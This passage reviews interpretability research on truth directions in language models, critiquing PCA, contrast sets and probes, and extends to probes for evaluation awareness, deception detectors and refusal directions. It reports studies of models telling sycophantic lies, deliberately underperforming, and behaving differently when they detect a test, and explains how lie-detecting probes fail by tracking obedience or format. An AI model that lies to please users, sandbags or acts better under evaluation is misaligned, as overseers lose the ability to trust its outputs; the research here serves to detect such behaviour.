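Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that the model needs more context to learn the grid than the ring. They interpret this as a bias against complex structures, since the grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16. Copying could also cause this difference. A walk on the ring returns to the same few words sooner, so the model has examples to copy earlier, and each word has two possible successors, compared with up to four on the grid.

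Their causal experiments are more direct. In the first, they took pairs of texts, one from each graph, that ended in the same word. They copied the activation at the final position from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the source graph, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete transfer. The result was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. But the model has 32 layers, so by layer 30 this activation almost determines the prediction. Replacing it would transfer the preference whether the model had copied or inferred the graph.

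They tried to rule out copying by testing neighbours that never appeared next to the final word in the receiving text. From layer 26, the transferred activation favoured these neighbours too. However, the activation came from a 1,400-token walk on the graph in which they are neighbours, and that walk almost certainly included steps between them and the final word. The test therefore shows that the activation carries information from its original context, but it doesn't rule out copying.

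In the second experiment, they computed the difference in mean activations between grid and ring contexts and added multiples of it to activations in new ring contexts. At its natural size, this vector moved the model's preference 9% of the way towards the grid. At five times that size, it moved the preference 45% of the way, while random vectors of the same length moved it 2% and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. This is good evidence for a direction that distinguishes the two graphs and affects the output, but it doesn't show how the model computes that direction. The vector also had much less effect on neighbours that were missing from the receiving text.

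Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and structure inference operate side by side. That remains possible, especially since simple mixing doesn't explain why the grid appears so late. A sharper test would end each walk with the same unrelated word, follow it with one of the 16 grid words, and average only the activations at that last position. Every grid word would then have the same predecessor, so if PCA still recovered the grid, previous-token mixing at that position could not be the cause.

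## Do true and false statements separate along one direction?

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether language models have a single "truth direction", and much of the early evidence came from PCA plots. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from three LLaMA-2 models on simple statements about topics such as cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, true and false statements from any one dataset separated along the top two components. The first component computed from the plain city statements also separated true from false statements in other datasets.

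The direction separating true from false statements differed between some datasets. Marks and Tegmark had subtracted each dataset's own mean, so differences between the means can't explain this. In LLaMA-2-13B, plain city statements separated along one axis and negated ones along a roughly perpendicular axis. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions, so true "larger" statements lay at the same end as false "smaller" ones. In the 70B model, both kinds of comparison separated along a common direction. In the 7B model, the points clustered by surface details, such as whether a statement contained the word "eighty".

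The angle also changed from layer to layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true city statements was opposite for plain and negated statements in early layers, perpendicular at about layer 12, and the same in later layers. Plots of an early layer, a layer near 12 and a later layer would therefore each support a different conclusion about how the model represents truth in negated statements.

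### Two features, one of which changes sign

Marks and Tegmark explain these angles with two features. One, f⁺, correlates with truth in both datasets. The other, f⁻, correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. For the city statements, f⁺ could be truth itself and f⁻ could be close association. Paris and France are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement behaves like f⁻. Its correlation with truth was +0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

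A short calculation shows how much this can explain. Let f⁺ and f⁻ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Half of each dataset is true. After centring, the activations are

plain: h = t(a f⁺ + b f⁻)

negated: h = t(a f⁺ − b f⁻).

Truth shifts f⁺ by a in both datasets, but it shifts f⁻ by b in one and by −b in the other. The two datasets therefore separate along (a, b) and (a, −b), and the cosine of the angle between these axes is

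(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

If b is much larger than a, the cosine is close to −1 and the axes are nearly opposite. If a and b are equal, the axes are perpendicular, and if a is much larger, they nearly coincide. For the axes to rotate across layers, a only has to grow relative to b.

Pooling equal numbers of plain and negated statements gives a variance of a² along f⁺ and b² along f⁻. The covariance between the two coordinates is +ab in the plain statements and −ab in the negated ones, so it cancels. The principal components of the pooled data are therefore f⁺ and f⁻, and PC1 is f⁺ if a exceeds b and f⁻ if b exceeds a.

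With a = 1 and b = 2, true and false statements separate perfectly within each dataset. In the pooled data, PC1 is f⁻, with 80% of the variance. True plain statements and false negated ones lie at +2 on PC1, while false plain statements and true negated ones lie at −2. Each end has half of the true statements and half of the false ones, so PC1 does not separate true from false. PC2 still separates them perfectly, but any unrelated feature with a variance between 1 and 4 would replace it in a plot of the first two components.

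An uneven mix is more misleading, because a reader could mistake PC1 for a noisy truth direction. If 80% of the statements are plain, the covariances no longer cancel, and PC1 tilts about 19° from f⁻ towards f⁺. It then sorts 80% of the statements correctly, and all of its errors are negated statements.

Labels solve the problem if the mix is balanced, because the f⁻ parts cancel and the difference in means over the pooled data is 2a f⁺. A probe built from the difference in means of the plain statements alone points along (a, b) and gives a negated statement the score t(a² − b²). With a = 1 and b = 2, that score has the wrong sign for every negated statement, even though f⁺ perfectly separates true from false statements in both datasets. A probe's failure to transfer therefore does not show that the model lacks a shared direction. Consistent with this, Marks and Tegmark found that probes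 generalised better when the training data also contained the opposite statements.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a real case in which b exceeds a. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axes for plain and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, which would make b about 1.6 times a. Vicidomini scored the directions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. The axis from plain statements scored 0.981 on held-out plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The sum of the two axes scored 0.954 on negated statements.

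Vicidomini then pooled the differences between true and false versions of plain and negated statements and computed their main direction without using the polarity labels. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with f⁻ and 0.157 with the general truth direction, as expected from the derivation when b is larger.

### A two-dimensional subspace

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave this account its best-known form. They describe a general truth direction, t_G, and a polarity-sensitive one, t_P, where polarity means whether a statement is plain or negated. With p = +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones, the model is

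h = μ + t · t_G + t · p · t_P.

Apart from the mean μ, the algebra is the same as before, with t_G in place of f⁺ and t_P in place of f⁻. Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in versions of LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. It explains why earlier classifiers trained on plain statements had failed on negated ones. A classifier that uses both directions classified simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. According to a reply in an online discussion of the paper, the experiments could not rule out that t_G is a combination of several features of the model rather than an elementary one, although it had worked on new topics, new kinds of statement and lies that the model itself produced.

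The product t · p is +1 whenever the statement would be true without the "not". Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, separated this property from truth and from polarity in Llama-2-7B. For each city they took four statements, plain and negated, with the correct country and an incorrect one. Adding the four activations together reinforces whatever the statements share, such as the city, and cancels whatever differs in a balanced way. They looked for the directions with the most cancellation. The first separated true from false statements of both polarities, the second separated statements by whether the city and country matched, and the third by whether they contained "not". The method guarantees that the three directions are perpendicular, but not that they match these properties so cleanly.

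Schouten and Bloem also show that the leading components of ordinary PCA can fail to separate true from false statements. They took the difference between the two statements in each contrasting pair and tested how well each principal component of these differences classified the statements. At the final full stop, PC1 was at chance on the city statements (51% accuracy), while PC2 reached 97%. For number comparisons, PC1 to PC3 were all close to chance and PC4 reached 94%. At the answer word, PC1 reached 99% on cities and 100% on comparisons.

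Truth can look simpler than it is when statements end with the answer word, because the two statements in a pair then end in different words. In Vicidomini's tests on six models, the AUROC of a full linear probe was on average 0.094 higher than that of a single direction when every statement ended with a full stop, but only 0.016 higher without the full stop. Vicidomini attributes the change to the identity of the answer word, which the probe could detect even from the model's input embeddings.

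A second dimension can also come from how researchers define the classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes in 16 models to distinguish statements that were true, false or neither. The "is-true" and "is-false" directions were not exact opposites. Their effective rank was 1.93, where 1 would mean that both lie on one line and 2 that they are perpendicular. Three equally spaced classes would give almost exactly this number, since any two of their directions would have a cosine of −0.5. The extra dimension may therefore describe the "neither" class rather than a second aspect of truth.

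### The same model at different depths

The balance between t_G and t_P shifts from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosines in the last column are rough because they come from the formula above, which assumes that the two directions are perpendicular.

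| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G | Implied cosine between plain and negated axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.6 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Middle layers | Falling | Larger than t_P's share | Positive |

Accordingly, probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. They transferred well to negated statements in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where the shares happen to be equal. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

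That conclusion fits the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. Poulis and colleagues' claim that early-layer probes mainly capture sentence polarity is less convincing, because a probe trained only on plain statements has no variation in polarity to learn from. Such a probe more likely detects whether the city and country belong together.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested the same kind of transfer in eight Llama models on six topics. They trained probes on plain statements and counted the transfer as successful if the AUROC on the negated versions was above 0.5. This threshold is low, since an AUROC of 0.51 is useless in practice, but it detects whether the angle between the two axes has the right sign.

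| Model (base and chat versions) | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 in both |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 in both |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 in both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 (base), 6 of 6 (chat) |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently and that some models lack a consistent truth direction. The trend with capability is plausible and matches the earlier plots, but the second conclusion doesn't follow from their results because they used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where t_P is still as strong as t_G. They also found no transfer in Llama-2-7B, but Schouten and Bloem found a direction in that model that separates true from false city statements, both affirmative and negated. Schouten and Bloem used layer 16 and included negated statements when they fitted the direction, while Bao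 and colleagues used layer 12 or 13 and fitted theirs without negated statements. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

Two more results from Bao and colleagues suggest that the probes detect something the model has learned. In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 in the trained model. Probes trained on single statements, plain and negated, also transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did clearly better with "and".

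Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and tested them on plain, negated and joined statements about cities. The average AUROC at layer 25 was 0.96, and it rose to 1.0 when the prompt began with an instruction to assess the statement. Arithmetic and geography share little vocabulary and no facts, so this transfer is some of the best evidence for a general truth direction.

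But the probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on statements listing five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. Sums with two or three operations were also difficult. The model may not have computed the answers to these tasks by the end of the statement, which would leave little information about truth for any direction to capture.

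### Probes that don't transfer between tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion from seven question-answering datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer was correct. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly to each other's datasets. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and NQ, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

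More varied training data did not help. Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. The best linear combination of six probes, each trained on one of the other datasets, also did much worse. On a t-SNE plot, the activations clustered mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was correct. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

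Their labels measure something different from the labels in the studies of simple statements. A model that gives a wrong answer may still represent that answer as true. The probes may therefore have learned signs that the model is unsure or that the question is hard, which could well differ between biology and arithmetic. The result is strong evidence against a universal error detector, but weaker evidence against a general representation of truth.

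### The Truthfulness Spectrum study

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile these findings. They propose that directions of different generality coexist in a model, from one that works in every domain to others that work in only one. They tested this on ten kinds of data:

- Five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The first four datasets each contain about 1,200 statements, half of them true. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the statements, and the researchers filtered them by hand. The ethical dataset contains 4,000 short examples from an existing collection.
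- Sycophantic lies. The researchers first recorded a model's answer to a science question. They then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, it counted as a lie. The honest controls had the same question and user, but the user preferred the model's original answer.
- "Expectation-inverted" lies. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the instruction and counted as the lie.
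- Three existing tests of deception, which involve insider trading, role-playing and deliberate underperformance.

The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Ying and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 33 over the tokens of each reply and trained logistic regression probes. They repeated key experiments on smaller Llama and Qwen models.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 within its own domain. Probes for the five types of truth also transferred well to one another, and they transferred to some of the deception tests, but they scored about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. A score that far below chance suggests a feature that changes sign between the datasets. Literal truth is an obvious candidate, because the expectation-inverted dataset labels true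 statements as lies.

A probe trained on all domains together did about as well in each as the best probe trained on a single domain. Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that a general direction exists and that training on a single domain had failed to find it.

The joint probe shows that one direction can separate true from false statements in all ten domains, but the model may not have a feature that the domains share. Suppose each domain had its own truth direction, perpendicular to the other nine, along which true and false statements lay 8 standard deviations apart. The sum of the ten directions would separate true from false in every domain by 8/√10 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations, for an AUROC of about 0.96. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues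 suggest that their general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones, partly because steering with the general directions worked less well.

Transfer to a domain absent from training is a better test of a shared feature. By that test, the five types of truth have much in common with each other but little with sycophantic lying. The shared feature may still be something other than truth. Some of the false statements came from inserting "not" into true ones, so "not" is correlated with falsehood in four of the five datasets.

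Some of the gap between sycophancy and the other domains seems to arise in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In the Qwen models, this drop appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights (regularisation).

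### Why perpendicular probes can agree

The ordinary cosine between two probes can be badly misleading. In the Truthfulness Spectrum study, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, although the two domains' probes were nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the activations having almost all of their variance in fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions. Weights on the remaining dimensions hardly affect a probe's output but count fully in the cosine.

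The remedy is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)).

For example, suppose the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 0.0001, and the two probes are w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is +0.98, because the second coordinate barely varies and both probes rank the inputs almost entirely by the first.

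Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, the Mahalanobis cosine always explained at least 95% of the variance, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

The formula makes this success less surprising. Probe A gives an input h the score w_A · h, so w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test inputs, and the whole expression is their correlation. If probe B was trained on the test domain and sorts it almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow B's will also do well. The measure helps explain transfer, but it can't predict how a probe will do in a domain without labels, because w_B comes from labelled data in that domain. It also depends on the mix of test inputs, because Σ is computed from them.

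This weakens one part of the case for separate truth directions, because low cosine similarities like those Azizian and colleagues report don't show that two probes measure different things. The failed transfers they report are still evidence, since a better measure of similarity does not make a probe more accurate.

### Stratified INLP

To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction it found. Their version, Stratified INLP, works from the most general directions to the most specific:

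1. Train a probe on all domains together and scale its direction v to length 1.
2. Delete that direction from every activation by replacing h with h − (v · h)v.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. The paper describes five such general directions.
4. Do the same for smaller groups of domains. The paper lists three directions for four of the types of truth, then six for definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
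5. Finally, train and delete probes within each single domain, which gives four specific directions per domain.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four also worked across domains. Most of the specific directions were accurate in their own domain but near chance elsewhere. The paper's appendix gives a different schedule of deletions, with one more group of domains and up to ten directions per group, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

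A single feature can also produce several accurate directions. When the noise is normally distributed and the same in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction Σ_w⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference in means and Σ_w is the covariance within each class. Unless this direction is parallel to δ, deleting it leaves part of δ behind. Suppose a single truth feature shifts activations by δ = (10, 10), and the noise has a variance of 1 on the first axis and 4 on the second. The probe points along (1, 0.25). After this direction is deleted, a second probe can still classify about 97% of statements correctly. Stratified INLP is therefore better evidence that some signals are specific to a domain than that there are five general ones.

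Ying and colleagues also used LEACE, a method that removes all linearly readable information about a label while changing the activations as little as possible. They erased one type of truth at a time and retrained the probes. Probes for the other types were still perfect on their own data, but they now transferred to some domains and not to others. This suggests that some directions are shared by several domains but not by all. The researchers then fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, and subspaces shared by three to six domains received the most weight. That estimate is rough because the model adds up contributions to AUROC, which cannot rise above 1 however many shared directions a probe uses.

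### One direction, a few, or many

The three main positions each explain part of the evidence:

| Position | Results it explains | Results it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| One general direction | Transfer from arithmetic to city statements; alignment of plain and negated statements in later layers and larger models | Reversed transfer in early layers; failure on sycophantic lies |
| A small subspace | Reversed transfer between plain and negated statements; truth appearing in PC2 instead of PC1 | Failed transfer between question-answering tasks, which do not differ in polarity |
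| Many domain-specific directions | Failed transfer between those tasks, even after training on six of them; the specific directions from Stratified INLP | Transfer between very different topics; transfer among the five types of truth |

The spectrum hypothesis fits all of these results, but it is harder to refute because some mixture of general and specific directions can explain almost any pattern of success and failure. It would be more informative if it predicted which new domains a probe will fail on before anyone has labelled them.

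The positions also differ partly because they rest on different pools of inputs. In a pool of only plain statements, t_G and t_P always move together, so no analysis can tell them apart and truth looks one-dimensional. Adding negated statements reveals the second direction, and adding further tasks can reveal more. Vicidomini compared a single direction with a full linear probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a uniform set of little-known facts, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.792 and the full probe 0.854. When Vicidomini mixed those facts with questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a single direction fitted to the mixed pool reached only 0.638, but the full probe still reached 0.841, so most of the information about truth was still there.

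## How does the choice of contrast set decide which direction is found?

A contrast set isolates a concept only if nothing else differs systematically between its two sides. Suppose an activation has the form

h = μ + s·a + c·b + everything else,

where s is +1 on one side and −1 on the other, a is the concept's direction, c is +1 or −1 for some other property, and b is that property's direction. The difference in means is then

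μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2a + (c̄⁺ − c̄⁻)b,

where c̄⁺ and c̄⁻ are the averages of c on the two sides. If the property is equally common on both sides, b drops out, however much variance it has. If it is more common on one side, part of b stays in the direction, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

Researchers also look for concept directions with PCA, either on the pooled activations from both sides of the contrast or on the differences between paired inputs. Taking differences cancels whatever the paired inputs share, but a property that differs within pairs remains in the differences, even if it is balanced across the whole dataset.

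As an invented example, take pairs of one true and one false statement, with four properties that each have their own axis:

- Truth is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones.
- Topic is +3 for geography and −3 for history. Both members of a pair have the same topic, and each topic covers half the pairs.
- Style is +1 for the true statements, which come from an encyclopaedia, and −1 for the false ones, which an AI model wrote.
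- Tense is +2 for past and −2 for present. Each pair has one of each, and the true statement is in the past tense half the time.

| Method | Result | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Truth and style in equal parts | Anything more common on one side |
| PCA on the pooled sides | Topic (60%), tense (27%), then truth and style blended (13%) | Anything with high variance, even if balanced |
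| PCA on paired differences, uncentred | Tense (67%), then truth and style blended (33%) | Anything that differs within pairs |
| PCA on paired differences, centred | Tense (100%) | Anything whose difference varies from pair to pair |

Centring the paired differences removes truth altogether, because the true statement in each pair is always 2 higher on the truth axis and centring subtracts any constant. Swapping the two members in a random half of the pairs avoids this. Truth and style always occur together in this dataset, so none of the methods can separate them without different inputs.

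### Benchmark format mistaken for evaluation

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that detects a test could behave better during it than afterwards. Researchers have looked for this ability by training probes to separate benchmark questions from messages that people send to chatbots. The two kinds of input also differ in format, since benchmark questions often have lettered answer options and chat messages rarely do.

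Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied context and format separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study used four kinds of prompt:

- Evaluation prompts in benchmark format: questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.
- Deployment prompts in casual format: opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.
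- Deployment prompts in benchmark format: ShareGPT messages that another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or word problems.
- Evaluation prompts in casual format: the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

The standard probe was trained on only the first two kinds, so context and format always changed together in its training data. A second probe was trained on all four. The table shows the percentage of each kind that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

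| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's scores tracked format in every column. Truth probes trained only on plain statements have the same problem. When context and format point in opposite directions, the one with the larger effect on the activations decides the score. Crossing the two properties makes format equally common on both sides of the contrast, so its effect cancels.

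Devbunova ruled out some simpler explanations. The benchmark questions were originally longer than the chat messages, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova matched the two sets by length. When chat messages were rewritten in an academic tone but kept their structure, almost all were still classified as deployment. DeepSeek-V3, which did the rewriting, sometimes filled in answers to the multiple-choice rewrites. Until Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe classified only 55–70% of those rewrites as evaluation.

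The experiment is strong evidence that the standard contrast finds format. It is weaker evidence that the second probe finds evaluation context, because the four kinds of prompt come from different sources. Both deployment sets come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation set does, so a probe that detected ShareGPT material would produce much the same results. The probe could also be detecting DeepSeek's writing, which appears only in the rewritten set. Its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so its high accuracy can't rule out either explanation. A MuTual opening line is also a poor example of evaluation, since a single line of dialogue doesn't test much. Devbunova acknowledges that it is only a proxy.

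A better test would use evaluation questions and user messages from datasets that the probe has never seen. One AI model would rewrite both in both formats, and researchers would measure the probe's accuracy on all four combinations. If the probe had learned to recognise sources, its accuracy would fall towards chance. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. This suggests that the probes learned to recognise sources but does not establish it, because the prompts resemble requests from malicious users and the model might not represent them as tests.

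### What survives in paired prompts

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed looking for truth without labels by turning each question into a pair of texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no". One of their unsupervised methods subtracts each side's mean, which removes the difference between the words "yes" and "no", and then runs PCA on the paired differences. They hoped the main remaining difference would be whether the answer is correct.

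Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can be something else. They added a random word, "banana" or "shed", to both members of each pair, and the methods often found a direction that tracked the word instead of the correct answer. This is surprising at first, because the members share the word and it should cancel. It can survive if the model represents a combination of the word and the answer. Let s be +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", t be +1 if "yes" is correct and −1 if not, and w be +1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed":

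h = s·y + w·v + s·t·k + s·w·x.

Here y, v, k and x are perpendicular directions for the answer, the added word, correctness and the combination. The difference within a pair is

2y + 2t·k + 2w·x.

The word's own direction, v, cancels, and subtracting the means removes y, so PC1 is k or x, whichever is longer. The method does not favour correctness. It is unclear how often models represent such combinations when nobody has added an obvious distractor.

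Labels don't fully solve the problem, because they identify which side each input belongs to but not which difference between the sides matters. A common way to train deception probes is to place the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. The two inputs differ only in their instructions, so the wording of the instructions is likely to matter much more than the choice of facts.

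In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance among 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on the options the researchers compared, and including more unusual instructions would probably raise the instructions' share.

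A probe trained with the usual pair of instructions, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an AUROC of 0.374 on a test of lying under pressure. A pair written about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of many pairs after seeing how each one scored on the same test.

### Lie detectors that track obedience

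*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) compared several earlier probes on the same tests. Three models answered yes/no questions, once as the default assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, giving 8,916 responses. The assistant's answers were true and the characters' answers were false, so a probe could label every answer correctly by detecting the system prompt, the opening instruction that assigns the role. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt.

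They then built three tests in which the false answer, rather than the true one, has a property that usually accompanies truth. In the first, the false answer is more likely because earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers. In the second, the false answer matches a character's private belief. In the third, the false answer follows the instructions. For example, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

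The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on the character dataset and the instruction-following test.

| Contrast behind the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same kind of statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| "Honest" and "untruthful" instructions, PCA on paired differences | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
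| "Honest" and "dishonest" instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
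| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe, with forced wrong answers in its training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient correct one. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training chatbots to be honest makes honesty a form of compliance, so the two occur together in most contrast sets. The one earlier probe that passed this test, built from answers to "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.000 on the test of a character's private belief, so it hadn't found a truth direction either.

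The two probes based on "yes" and "no" each contrast just one pair of answers, so each direction contains everything that differs between those two words in that context. The method also matters. The two probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions used the same source of facts and nearly the same instructions, but with both answers after the character's prompt, the PCA version scored 0.824 and the logistic regression version 0.438. They also used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

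The researchers trained the new probe on true and false statements, plain and negated, in chat format, and on questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. They labelled both possible answers to each question by factual correctness. For these questions, the true answer goes against the instruction and is unlikely. The perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to break that link. The 0.976 on the character dataset is more informative, although a system prompt makes the false answer the expected one there too.

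Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The scores also depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when the model is openly playing a character. Someone trying to detect an intention to deceive might not want a probe to flag the medieval physician.

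### Directions that share a baseline

Researchers often compute one direction for each of several categories and compare the directions by cosine similarity. If they subtract the same baseline to get every direction, the cosines will be positive even when the categories have nothing in common.

Let m_i be the mean activation of category i and b the mean of the shared baseline, both measured from a common centre. The direction for category i is d_i = m_i − b, and the dot product of two such directions is

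d_i · d_j = m_i · m_j − m_i · b − m_j · b + |b|².

If the means are independent, the first three terms are zero on average. If each mean also has an expected squared length of σ², d_i · d_j averages σ² and the squared length of each direction averages 2σ². In a high-dimensional space, both quantities stay close to their averages, so the cosine is about σ²/(2σ²) = 1/2.

Three unrelated points in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart, so they form a roughly equilateral triangle. The two category directions are the sides that meet at the baseline, so the angle between them is about 60° and its cosine is about 1/2.

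If the baseline and category means have different expected squared lengths, σ_b² and σ_c², the expected cosine is σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_c²). A baseline twice as far from the centre as the categories gives 0.8. An unusual baseline can therefore make unrelated categories look almost identical.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-it. Some kinds involved harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes, and others involved requests that the model can't fulfil or that lack necessary information. Each direction was the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts that should lead to refusal and 32 benign ones. The cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and Joad and colleagues concluded that the directions are distinct but related.

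The average over all 55 pairs is 0.55, close to what the shared baseline alone would produce. The benign prompts for ten of the 11 categories came from a single dataset, WildGuardMix. For nine of those ten, the refusal prompts came from other datasets, SorryBench and CoCoNot, so those nine directions also contain whatever distinguishes WildGuardMix's benign prompts from other text.

Joad and colleagues' published cosine similarities can be used to check whether the baseline matters. If it does, the directions for CoCoNot's four non-safety categories should be more similar to safety directions whose two sides come from different datasets than to those whose two sides come from the same dataset.

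| Safety-related directions | Source of the benign prompts | Average cosine with the four non-safety categories |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, four categories | WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |

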